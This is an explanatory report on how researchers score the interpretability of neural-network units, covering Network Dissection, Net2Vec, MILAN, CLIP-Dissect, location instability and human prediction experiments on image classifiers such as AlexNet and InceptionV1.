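# Interpretability scores for neural networks and why most were built for convolutional image models

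## What an interpretability score is

An interpretability score is a number meant to measure how well people can understand what a neural network, or part of one, computes. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these weights, and an engineer who reads them one by one learns very little about how the network gets from a photograph to the word "dog". Researchers use interpretability scores to compare networks and to test whether a change in training makes a network easier to understand. The best-known scores come from work on networks that process images.

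### Units, activations and directions

A network processes its input in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A unit is the part of the network that receives a score. The simplest unit is a single neuron. The number it outputs for a given input is its activation, which might be 8.2 for a photograph of a bicycle and 0.1 for a photograph of a lake. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings 19 earlier studies under one notation and counts as a unit anything that turns an input into a single number. This excludes larger components that output a list of numbers.

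In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. If the input is a customer record with an age, an income and a count of late payments, each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all three. The order of the columns doesn't matter, because swapping two columns along with their weights leaves the sum unchanged. An image must be flattened into one long list of pixels before it enters this kind of layer, and the textbook section *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* points out that this discards which pixels sit next to one another.

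A convolutional layer keeps information about where in the image a pattern appears. It slides a small filter, say five by five weights, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Each filter makes one unit, called a channel, and the grid of its outputs is its activation map. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes channels in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each channel covering a different orientation. A researcher can lay a curve channel's activation map over the photograph to see where the channel responded, which is not possible with the single number a fully connected neuron gives per photograph.

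To score a unit, a researcher records its activations on a set of inputs called the probe set. This might be ten thousand street photographs or a few thousand paragraphs of web text. Many scores also require concepts, which are properties of an input that people can name and label, such as "wheel", "negation" or "late payment".

A basis is the set of directions along which a researcher reads a layer's output. A layer of 256 neurons outputs 256 numbers for each input, which together define a point in a 256-dimensional space. The neurons are the obvious axes, but any other full set of perpendicular directions carries the same information. Suppose that neuron A responds to wheels and neuron B to fur. A researcher could instead read the sum A + B and the difference A − B. The sum is high for both bicycles and cats, so it looks hard to interpret, but the sum and difference together carry the same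 information as A and B, and a next layer with adjusted weights could use them equally well.

Whether neurons deserve special attention depends on the architecture. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls a basis privileged when the architecture treats its directions differently from others, for example by applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Meaningful directions may then line up with neurons, though they don't have to. There is no reason to expect this alignment without a privileged basis.

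A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues used synthesized images to argue that it isn't responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. Such neurons can arise from superposition, in which a layer represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. They can also arise from a rotation like the one above. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) and Shi, Li and colleagues' *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) both stress that rotation can produce polysemantic neurons with no superposition at all. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer, and that neurons in the early layers of language models are often extremely polysemantic.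 A layer whose neurons score poorly may therefore hold nothing that people would recognize, or it may hold recognizable things along other directions.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find those other directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active entries from a large dictionary. Each entry has a direction, called a feature, and researchers can score features instead of neurons. A layer of 500 neurons might get a dictionary of 10,000 features, one of which is active mainly on sentences that contain a negation. However, Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A score therefore means little without a baseline, which is the score reachable with no understanding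 of the unit, for example by chance, with a shuffled explanation or on an untrained network.

### Scores for units, for networks and for explanations

An interpretability score is a rating of a unit, a whole network or an explanation method. A unit such as a channel might score 0.3 for how closely its activation map follows the wheels in a set of photographs. Researchers either combine unit scores into a single score for the network or compute the network's score directly, for instance from the size of the decision tree needed to imitate it.

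Scores for explanation methods rate a tool. The standard example of such a tool is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels in an image whose change would most alter the network's output. The blog post *Interpretability in ML* describes a check that compares the map for a trained network with the map for a network with random weights. If the two look alike, the map mostly reflects the image. The basic gradient map changed, as it should, but a variant called Guided BackProp failed the check. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced pictures that looked much like real saliency maps. These results count against certain maps, but they don't show whether the network itself is easy or hard to understand.

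In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) trained one convolutional network on rotated handwritten digits and used three methods to pick typical examples of each digit. They then measured how far the network's outputs for those examples were from the digit the examples were supposed to represent. The result was 0.04 for K-medoids, 0.30 for MMD and 0.70 for ProtoDash. These differences come entirely from the methods, because the network was the same throughout.

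This report covers unit scores and network scores. These are not fully separate from scores for explanations, because many unit scores depend on a written description. Someone proposes "dog faces" for a neuron, and the score measures how well that description fits the neuron's activations. A low score may mean that the neuron is obscure or that the description was a bad guess. Treating the score as a property of the neuron assumes that the search would have found a fitting description if one existed.

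### What the word "interpretable" covers

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. This definition is reasonable, but nobody can compute it, so each interpretability score measures a substitute, which varies from score to score.

Some scores measure agreement with human concepts. A unit is interpretable by this definition to the extent that its activations follow a property people can name. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), a method for image networks, uses this definition. Its score depends on a list of concepts, so a unit that tracks a nameable property missing from the list will score badly.

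Another substitute is prediction. Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict what it will do on an input they have not seen. For whole models, Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation: people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. This test doesn't require a list of concepts, and a person may succeed without putting the pattern into words. But it takes human time, and the result depends on who the people are and how hard the test is.

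Simplicity can be measured without labels or human participants. A function counts as more interpretable if it has fewer parts or a shorter description. Doshi-Velez and Kim call such measures functionally grounded, meaning that a formal property is used as a proxy for human judgement. They think the approach is most appropriate when human experiments have already validated the proxy, and they ask how to compare a model that uses few input variables with one that uses few stored examples.

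These substitutes can give conflicting results for the same model. *Interpretability in ML* reports two decision trees of depth three for recognizing handwritten digits. One splits on nameable quantities, such as the digit's width and number of corners, and classifies 33% of the training images correctly. The other splits on raw pixel values and classifies 50% correctly. The two trees are equally simple by size, and a patient person could follow either to its answer. But only the first agrees with human concepts. A person can see why a digit less than 7.5 pixels wide is probably a 1, but not why one pixel in the second tree should matter more than its neighbour.

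Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" covers several distinct properties and that researchers often claim it in papers without saying which one they mean. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing its mechanism. He describes transparency at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance when a proof shows that training always arrives at a single solution.

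Lipton's test case is the common belief that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep networks are not. Linear models do have more algorithmic transparency. But nobody can simulate one with a great many inputs, and heavily engineered inputs make its weights meaningless to a reader. Even sensible-looking weights can change depending on which other inputs are included. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Because the same model can be interpretable under one definition and not under another, Lipton concludes that any claim about interpretability should first specify a definition.

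Lipton counts a deep enough decision tree as less transparent than a compact neural network. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020), in effect reply that a deep tree remains interpretable as long as its inputs are, just as the source code of Linux does, however overwhelming a developer may find it. They differ mainly over what "interpretable" means, and Lipton's point is that people use the word for different properties. In his terms, most unit scores relate to decomposability, while simplicity measures are closer to simulatability, and a network could do well on one and badly on the other.

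### Five choices behind a unit score

Oikarinen and colleagues break the evaluation of a unit's description into four components: the metric, the source of the concept labels, the granularity of the activations and the probe set. Their scheme covers only the scoring of a given unit. Comparing different kinds of network also requires considering how the units were picked and how their scores were combined. There are therefore five choices: which unit to score, which inputs to use, what counts as meaning, how to compute the match, and how to combine unit scores into one number for the network.

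The unit may be a neuron, a channel, some other direction or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The example of wheels and fur showed that this choice alone can make an otherwise clear result confusing.

The inputs limit what a score can reveal. If the probe set contained only animal photographs, InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron would look like a pure cat detector. The score also depends on what the researcher treats as one item, which may be a whole photograph or a single pixel, or in text a whole passage or a single token (a word or piece of a word). Oikarinen and colleagues add that the inputs used for scoring should not overlap with those that suggested the description, because a description can fit the inputs it came from by accident.

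What counts as a unit's meaning depends on the field. Zhang and colleagues list visual concepts such as colours, textures and parts for images, words for language, and motifs (recurring sequence patterns) for bioinformatics. The meaning may come from existing labels, human raters or another model. Most scores link it to the inputs that activate the unit. Another option is to test how the unit affects the network's output, typically by ablation, which means removing or overwriting the unit's activation and observing what changes. The two methods can give different results. Shi and colleagues note that the network may not use a feature even if the feature has a good description in words.

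Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example of how to compute the match. The probe set has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on only the first three, so "pet" is the right description. Recall is the share of the images activating the unit that show the concept. Precision is the share of the images showing the concept that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both activate the unit and show the concept, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

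| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correct description, "pet", gets the same recall as "animal", which is too broad, and the same precision as "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU is highest for "pet". The common procedure of showing people a unit's most activating images and asking whether a description fits them measures only recall, so it can't rule out descriptions that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 metrics by randomly removing correct labels or adding wrong ones. Only five reacted as a sound metric should: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (an average of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. They regard passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to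 be sound.

The last choice, how to combine the unit scores, can change which network ranks higher. Suppose every unit in one ten-unit network scores 0.5, while in another, five units score 1 and five score 0. The averages are identical, but the first network has more units above 0.4 (ten against five) and the second has more above 0.6 (five against none). Such reversals may be rare in practice, since Bau and colleagues, who count the distinct concepts that a layer's units detect, found that the ranking of their networks stayed stable when they moved the threshold. Counting distinct concepts also tends to favour layers with more units, which averaging does not, and gives no credit for a second unit that detects the same concept.

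## Matching units to labelled image regions

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) scores a convolutional channel by comparing the area of a photograph where the channel is strongly active with the area that people have labelled as a concept, such as a wheel, a lamp or grass. If the two overlap enough across a large set of images, the channel counts as a detector for that concept. Net2Vec (2018), MILAN (2022) and CLIP-Dissect (2022) are attempts to fix weaknesses in this method. These papers studied image networks of the 2010s and early 2020s, so their results are now of historical interest.

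### How Network Dissection computes a score

The method needs images with a label on every pixel. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one called Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"), which covers 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
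| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to 1,376. Bau and colleagues don't explain the difference, though words that belong to two categories would produce it. They merged synonyms, kept only concepts with at least ten images, and ignored positions such as "left" and "top", so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, and software assigned the colour names.

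To score a channel, a researcher first sets an activation threshold, T. They run the network on every Broden image, record the channel's activation at every position of every map, and choose T so that only 0.5% of these activations exceed it. Each channel gets its own threshold, so channels with large activations gain no advantage.

The activation map is much coarser than the photograph. In VGG-16, a common image classifier of the time, the maps of the last convolutional layer measure 14 by 14 positions. The method enlarges the map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values. The pixels at or above T form the channel's mask, M. The pixels that carry the concept's label form a second mask, L. The channel's score for the concept is

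IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over all images with at least one label from the concept's category.

Suppose a channel's masks select 50,000 pixels in total, wheels cover 200,000 pixels, and 20,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 50,000 + 200,000 − 20,000 = 230,000 pixels, so the IoU is 20,000 / 230,000 = 0.087.

That score looks low partly because the formula limits how high it can be. Even if all 50,000 selected pixels lay on wheels, the IoU would be 50,000 / 200,000 = 0.25. If the 50,000 pixels are 0.5% of the images, the images hold 10 million pixels and wheels cover 2% of them. A random mask of the same size would then hit about 1,000 wheel pixels, for an IoU of about 0.004.

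The method computes the IoU for every concept and labels the channel with the concept that scores highest. If that score is above 0.04, the channel is a detector for that concept. In the example, the channel would be a wheel detector unless another concept scored above 0.087. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer.

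### What Network Dissection found

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement in AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with five convolutional layers. They had trained it on Places205, a set of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. In an earlier study, raters had written descriptions of the network's units. New raters saw fifteen images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. The comparison covers only units for which raters had accepted a human-written description.

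| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with an accepted human description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Approval of human descriptions | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Approval of Network Dissection labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The automatic labels came closest to human quality in the last layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the paper, breaks the results down by type of concept. In conv5, raters approved 86% of the scene labels and 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels, although they approved 96% of the human descriptions of texture units. The texture units could be described, but often not with Broden's 47 texture words. The test is lenient towards broad descriptions, because raters saw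 only each unit's most active regions.

Szegedy and colleagues claimed in 2013 that single units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this on AlexNet's conv5 layer. They applied a random rotation, which replaces the layer's 256 channels with 256 weighted sums of them, and ran Network Dissection on the result. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

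As in the example of wheels and fur, the rotation removes no information, and the network's outputs need not change. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training still works with a rotated layer. They took an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on Places365 (a similar set with 365 kinds of scene), froze its convolutional layers and retrained the rest from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it.

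This is good evidence against the 2013 claim, at least for these networks. The experiment may also explain why people believed the claim, since some random combinations, such as one that resembled a head detector, looked convincing in their most activating images but had a lower IoU across the whole dataset. It also limits what the score can mean. Two networks that compute the same function can differ by 80% in unique detectors, so the count measures how well concepts line up with channels.

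Among networks trained on the same data, Zhou and colleagues found the largest number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer of ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks mostly did better. However, these layers have different numbers of channels, and VGG came first when they divided each count by the number of channels. They prefer the raw count, despite its possible bias towards large networks, because it reflects how many different concepts a layer covers.

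Training on scenes (Places) gave more detectors than training on single objects (ImageNet). Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene consists of several objects, which the network must recognize to tell a kitchen from a bedroom. Self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to write captions, and it developed many object detectors.

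Networks that differed only in their random starting weights had similar scores. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, considerably lowered the number of detectors even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that it makes it easier for a network to rotate its layers during training, with an effect like that of their random rotation. In a version of AlexNet without the fully connected layers, widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

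Networks with more object detectors also tended to provide better inputs for new classification tasks, but the relation was loose. On a test of recognizing human actions, the best network was a ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had fewer object detectors than the same architecture trained on Places.

### What the score leaves out

Some units that people could describe score low because Broden has no label for what they detect. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would also score low, since it would cover a tiny part of the "chair" pixels. To add a concept, someone has to outline it in many images.

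The vocabulary can also distort comparisons between networks. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) point out in *CLIP-Dissect* that Broden's labels overlap heavily with the categories in Places but leave out many ImageNet categories. Some of the advantage of networks trained on Places may therefore come from Broden's list of concepts.

The method also gives each unit only one label. The wheel detector in the example selected 30,000 pixels that weren't on wheels. Its IoU for wheels would be 0.087 whether those pixels were scattered over random backgrounds or all lay on dogs. In the second case the unit is polysemantic, but it still counts as one wheel detector. Bau and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. (Later methods allow logical combinations such as "horse or dog".)

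The cut-off of 0.04 has no deeper justification. It affects statements such as "this layer has 60 interpretable units", but not the ranking of networks. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a cut-off of 0.2 on individual images because they thought object parts needed a stricter criterion than colours and textures.

The cut-off also excludes concepts that cover too many or too few pixels. If a unit selects 0.5% of the pixels, the IoU can't exceed 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them, because 0.5 / 12.5 = 0.04. A unit could therefore fail the test for sky even if every pixel it selected was sky. The same limit applies to concepts that cover less than 0.02% of the pixels.

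Changing the 0.5% threshold can change a unit's label. Zhou and colleagues examined one unit that matched paintings and another that matched horses. With a looser threshold, both best matched the colour brown. They prefer the tight threshold because it reveals what is distinctive about each unit. That is reasonable, but the label then describes only the 0.5% of positions where the unit is most active, and the network also uses the unit's activations at other positions.

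Even a high IoU doesn't show that knowing a unit's label is enough to understand the unit. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places. A unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. For most of the 117 units whose labels changed, the old and new concepts were visually similar in some way, such as in shape, texture or colour. The units may have been responding partly to these simpler properties all along. If so, the label "dog" described the unit's computation poorly even though it matched the images.

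### Net2Vec and combinations of units

A layer with 256 channels can have at most 256 unique detectors under Network Dissection's rules, far fewer than the number of things a photograph can contain. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, concluded from this kind of counting that networks must represent at least some concepts with several channels at once. They measured how much combining channels improves a score.

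For each of the 682 Broden concepts with suitable pixel labels, they first found the single channel with the highest IoU. They then trained a weighted combination of all the channels in the layer to mark the same concept. Each channel adds its weight wherever its activation exceeds the 0.5% threshold, a sigmoid turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, and the positions above one half form the predicted region. They scored both the single channel and the combination on images they hadn't used to choose the channel or train the combination.

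In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the weighted combination of channels matched or beat the best single channel for 91.6% of concepts in conv1 and 75.7% in conv5. For some colours it was up to four times better. Many of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with few training images, for which the weights had overfitted.

Different kinds of concept needed different numbers of channels. When Fong and Vedaldi marked each concept's region using only the most useful conv5 channels, results were best with 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Concepts also often shared channels. About 15% of conv1 channels were each the best single channel for at least 20 concepts, although some of this overlap was unavoidable because concepts outnumbered channels by more than ten to one. One conv5 channel seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals and helped to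 mark sheep, horses and cows.

Their results also cast doubt on two of the earlier rankings. Combining channels raised the scores of supervised networks two- to fourfold and those of self-supervised networks five- to sixfold. The self-supervised networks evidently spread concepts over more channels, so counting single-channel detectors makes them look worse than they are. GoogLeNet's last layer did worse than VGG-16's, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to its coarser maps of 7 by 7 positions. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 by 14 maps beat VGG-16, so part of an architecture's score may reflect only the resolution of its maps.

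Fong and Vedaldi also tried a simpler task, deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in an image. They averaged each channel's activation map into one number and trained weights on these averages. The rotation problem hardly affects this version, because if the layer were rotated, a rotated set of weights would give exactly the same answers and the best achievable accuracy would stay the same. But the score is then much less informative about the units themselves. It shows that a trained classifier can extract "sheep" from the layer as a whole, whether or not any channel has a meaning that a person could recognize. It doesn't show that the network extracts "sheep" in the same way, or at all.

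The weights show how much each channel contributes to the combination. In conv5, the channels' weights for a concept correlated significantly with their individual IoU scores for about 82% of concepts. A channel that does well alone therefore usually matters in the combination too, so Network Dissection's labels remain useful as a partial description.

Another of Fong and Vedaldi's criticisms applies to any score computed over a whole dataset. Even the best single channel for "dog" had an IoU of zero on many dog photographs, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. A gallery of the channel's most activating images would not include these failures, so Fong and Vedaldi recommend showing examples from across the whole range of results.

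### MILAN and CLIP-Dissect

Combining units still leaves the vocabulary fixed. To avoid this limit, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a model, MILAN, to write descriptions. For each unit, they took the fifteen images that activated it most and masked everything except the regions where the unit was active. Three people then described what the regions had in common. The resulting dataset covers about 20,000 units from seven networks.

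MILAN writes a description d for a new unit by looking for a high value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the unit's set of masked images. The first term is high if people would be likely to describe these images with d. The second lowers the score of descriptions that people would give to almost any unit, and λ sets how strongly. Without it, vague phrases would win too often.

Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare MILAN's and Network Dissection's descriptions with human ones. They tested units from networks left out of MILAN's training. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24. For a ResNet trained on Places, the scores were 0.31 and 0.22. MILAN could produce descriptions such as "splashes of water", for which Network Dissection has no clear equivalent. It also made mistakes,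 such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes.

"Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features" also tested whether MILAN's descriptions were useful for changing a network. The experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of image, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. When the test images had random class names in the corner, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on test images without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Removing 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while removing units without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. The number 13 was chosen using the misleading test images, but a stopping rule that didn't use them still raised accuracy by 3.1 points. This is stronger evidence than an overlap score, because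 the descriptions led to a correct prediction about the network's behaviour.

MILAN's main drawback is that it depends on human descriptions. These are expensive to collect, and *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating explanations of neurons, notes that needing them limits MILAN's use on tasks unlike those in its dataset. The data also matters more than the choice of model. *DeViL* (2023) reports that ClipCap, an existing captioning model, reached an average BERTScore of 0.381 when trained on the same descriptions, compared with 0.362 for MILAN.

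CLIP-Dissect avoids both pixel labels and human descriptions of units. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts so that it can rate how well any text fits any image. Oikarinen and Weng's method has three steps:

1. CLIP rates every image in the probe set against every candidate concept, typically the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The researcher records the unit's activation on each image. For a channel, this is the average over its activation map.
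3. The unit gets the word whose ratings best match its activations.

The matching rule in the third step resembles MILAN's formula. It scores each word by its likelihood under CLIP for the unit's 100 most activating images, then subtracts a term for words that fit the other units in the layer equally well. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates, this rule gave the output units of a ResNet-50 their exact class name in 95% of cases, compared with 16% for plain cosine similarity.

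CLIP-Dissect doesn't need an activation map, because it can skip the averaging step when a unit outputs one number per image. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on fully connected units, but mainly on those in the output layers of a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18. These are the easiest fully connected units to label, because training forces each one to stand for a named class. Among the 267 ResNet-18 output units whose class name is in Broden, CLIP-Dissect named 58% correctly with Broden's vocabulary, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. The hidden units in their experiments were convolutional, except for a handful of examples from a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them together. They didn't measure how good the labels for the transformer were.

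Hernandez and colleagues went further by including 1,200 units from fully connected layers inside a vision transformer in their dataset. When they trained MILAN only on convolutional networks, its BERTScore on these units was 0.34, about the same as for transfers between convolutional networks. However, a vision transformer applies these layers separately to each patch, so every unit still has an activation for each position in the image. The result doesn't show that MILAN would work for a fully connected layer that receives a whole image, or a customer record, at once.

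Averaging a unit's activation map discards information about where in the image the unit was active. Oikarinen and Weng found that CLIP-Dissect often labels a simple pattern as something that has it. It labelled a unit that probably detects stripes "zebra" and one that probably detects blue "underwater", and it did not identify another unit's response to white backgrounds. The activation maps would have helped in these cases. The method also depends on what CLIP has learned, and may fail on specialized images such as those in astronomy.

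Hidden units have no correct answer to check against, so Oikarinen and Weng used crowdsourced raters, who saw a unit's ten most activating images and rated their agreement with its description from 1 to 5. The average was 3.57, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words. The gap is modest, given that random words should score close to 1. In a separate check, the descriptions fitted images from the top 0.1% of a unit's activations quite well but often fitted those from the top 1% and 5% poorly. Network Dissection's tight threshold has the same problem.

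Oikarinen and Weng also turned the match into an interpretability score. They chose a cut-off so that the units above it had an average human rating of at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this standard, 70% of the units in their ResNet-18 and 78% in their ResNet-50 were interpretable. Unlike the 0.04 cut-off, this one is based on human judgement, but Oikarinen and Weng still had to choose the minimum rating of 0.75.

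### Location instability

Unlike all these methods, the score Zhang, Wu and Zhu used doesn't require a name for what a unit detects. If a channel always responds to the same part of an animal, the place where it is most active should stay at a similar distance from landmarks such as the head. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) gives the example of a channel that detects shoulders, whose distance from the head should vary little between animals.

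Location instability is the standard deviation, across images, of the distance between a channel's highest activation and a landmark, averaged over landmarks. Each distance is expressed as a fraction of the image's diagonal. Suppose the distances to the head in three images are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. The standard deviation is 0.016, so the channel is stable. A less stable channel, with distances of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, has a standard deviation of 0.163. A network's score is the average over the channels in a layer, and lower is better.

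Unlike IoU, the measure works for parts that have no name, such as half a head. It also uses only the centre of the active region, so the result doesn't depend on estimating the region's exact size, as *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) points out. That size is difficult to estimate for channels deep in a network, which respond to large and poorly defined areas.

Zhang, Wu and Zhu used the score to evaluate a new training method. They added a term to the training objective that rewards each channel in the top convolutional layers for responding to a single place on objects of a single category. On thirty kinds of animal, average location instability fell from 0.146 to 0.091 in AlexNet and from 0.144 to 0.085 in VGG-16. Their stricter version of the IoU score also improved, from an average of 0.35 to 0.65 in AlexNet on six kinds of animal. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.6%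 to 96.7% when the task was to recognize one kind of animal at a time, but networks that had to distinguish several kinds usually became more accurate.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because the new objective directly rewards activity at a single spot, which is close to what location instability measures. Zhang, Wu and Zhu also cropped the photographs around each animal, so a channel that was always most active at the centre of the picture would score fairly well whenever the animals stood in similar poses, even if it did not detect a particular body part. They used only two or three landmarks per animal, which makes such misleading scores more likely. The score is also meaningless for units that detect colours or textures, since these can appear anywhere on an animal.

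## Testing whether people can predict a unit

Network Dissection and its successors score a unit by how well a label or description fits it. Researchers can also show people examples of what activates a unit and ask them to predict its response to new images. This is Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation applied to a single unit instead of a whole model.

### The two-choice task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to compare two ways of showing what a channel detects. One is to collect natural photographs that activate the channel strongly. The other, feature visualization, starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the channel's activation, producing a synthetic image. Much of the earlier work on InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) relied on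 these synthetic images, but nobody had measured how much they help people predict a hidden unit's activation.

Borowski and colleagues averaged each activation map of InceptionV1 into one number per image and ranked photographs from ImageNet by this number. In the standard version of the task, each trial has three steps:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the channel strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other.
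2. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the ranking.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the channel strongly, rates their confidence from 1 to 3 and then learns the correct answer.

The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. The reference images can be natural or synthetic, but the two new images are always natural.

Ten people who knew convolutional networks did the task for 45 channels. They were right 92% of the time with natural reference images, 82% with synthetic ones, and close to 50% with none. They were also more confident with natural images and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right. This surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included natural photographs only as a baseline and expected synthetic images to do better. Natural images worked better even for channels chosen because their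 synthetic images looked easy to interpret.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people, so later studies could recruit participants online. It also varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, participants scored 73% for natural images and about 65% for synthetic ones. With all eighteen reference images, they scored 91% and 72%.

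These figures are close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues designed the task to be easy. The two new photographs come from opposite extremes, so someone can do well without knowing how the channel responds to most images, which fall in between. Borowski and colleagues also say they were often surprised when participants found the correct image, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

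### Comparing nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the same task to compare networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They had some reason to expect larger networks to do better, because a network with more units might not need to use one unit for several properties, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

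The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. Two were vision transformers, and one was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small image changes designed to fool it. For each network, Zimmermann and colleagues chose 84 units by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Each unit received 30 valid responses, and a network's score was the average share of correct answers.

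The released dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, covers 767 units and more than 130,000 responses. Of those responses, 76,000 passed quality checks that excluded people who answered too fast, failed obvious trials or took part more than once.

All nine networks scored around 80% with natural reference images, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored somewhat lower. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but more accurate networks did not get higher interpretability scores. Synthetic images were less helpful than natural ones in all seven networks for which Zimmermann and colleagues could generate them, and tended to be least helpful in the most accurate networks.

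Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units so that they could detect a difference of about ten percentage points between two networks, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. Their results are therefore good evidence that scale doesn't improve this score by much, but weaker evidence about differences of two or three points.

The scores of individual units varied much more than the averages and were hard to predict. Later layers scored higher in the two networks trained on images with captions, but in most of the others a layer's position made little difference. Neither the sparseness of a unit's activations nor their concentration in one part of the image predicted its score.

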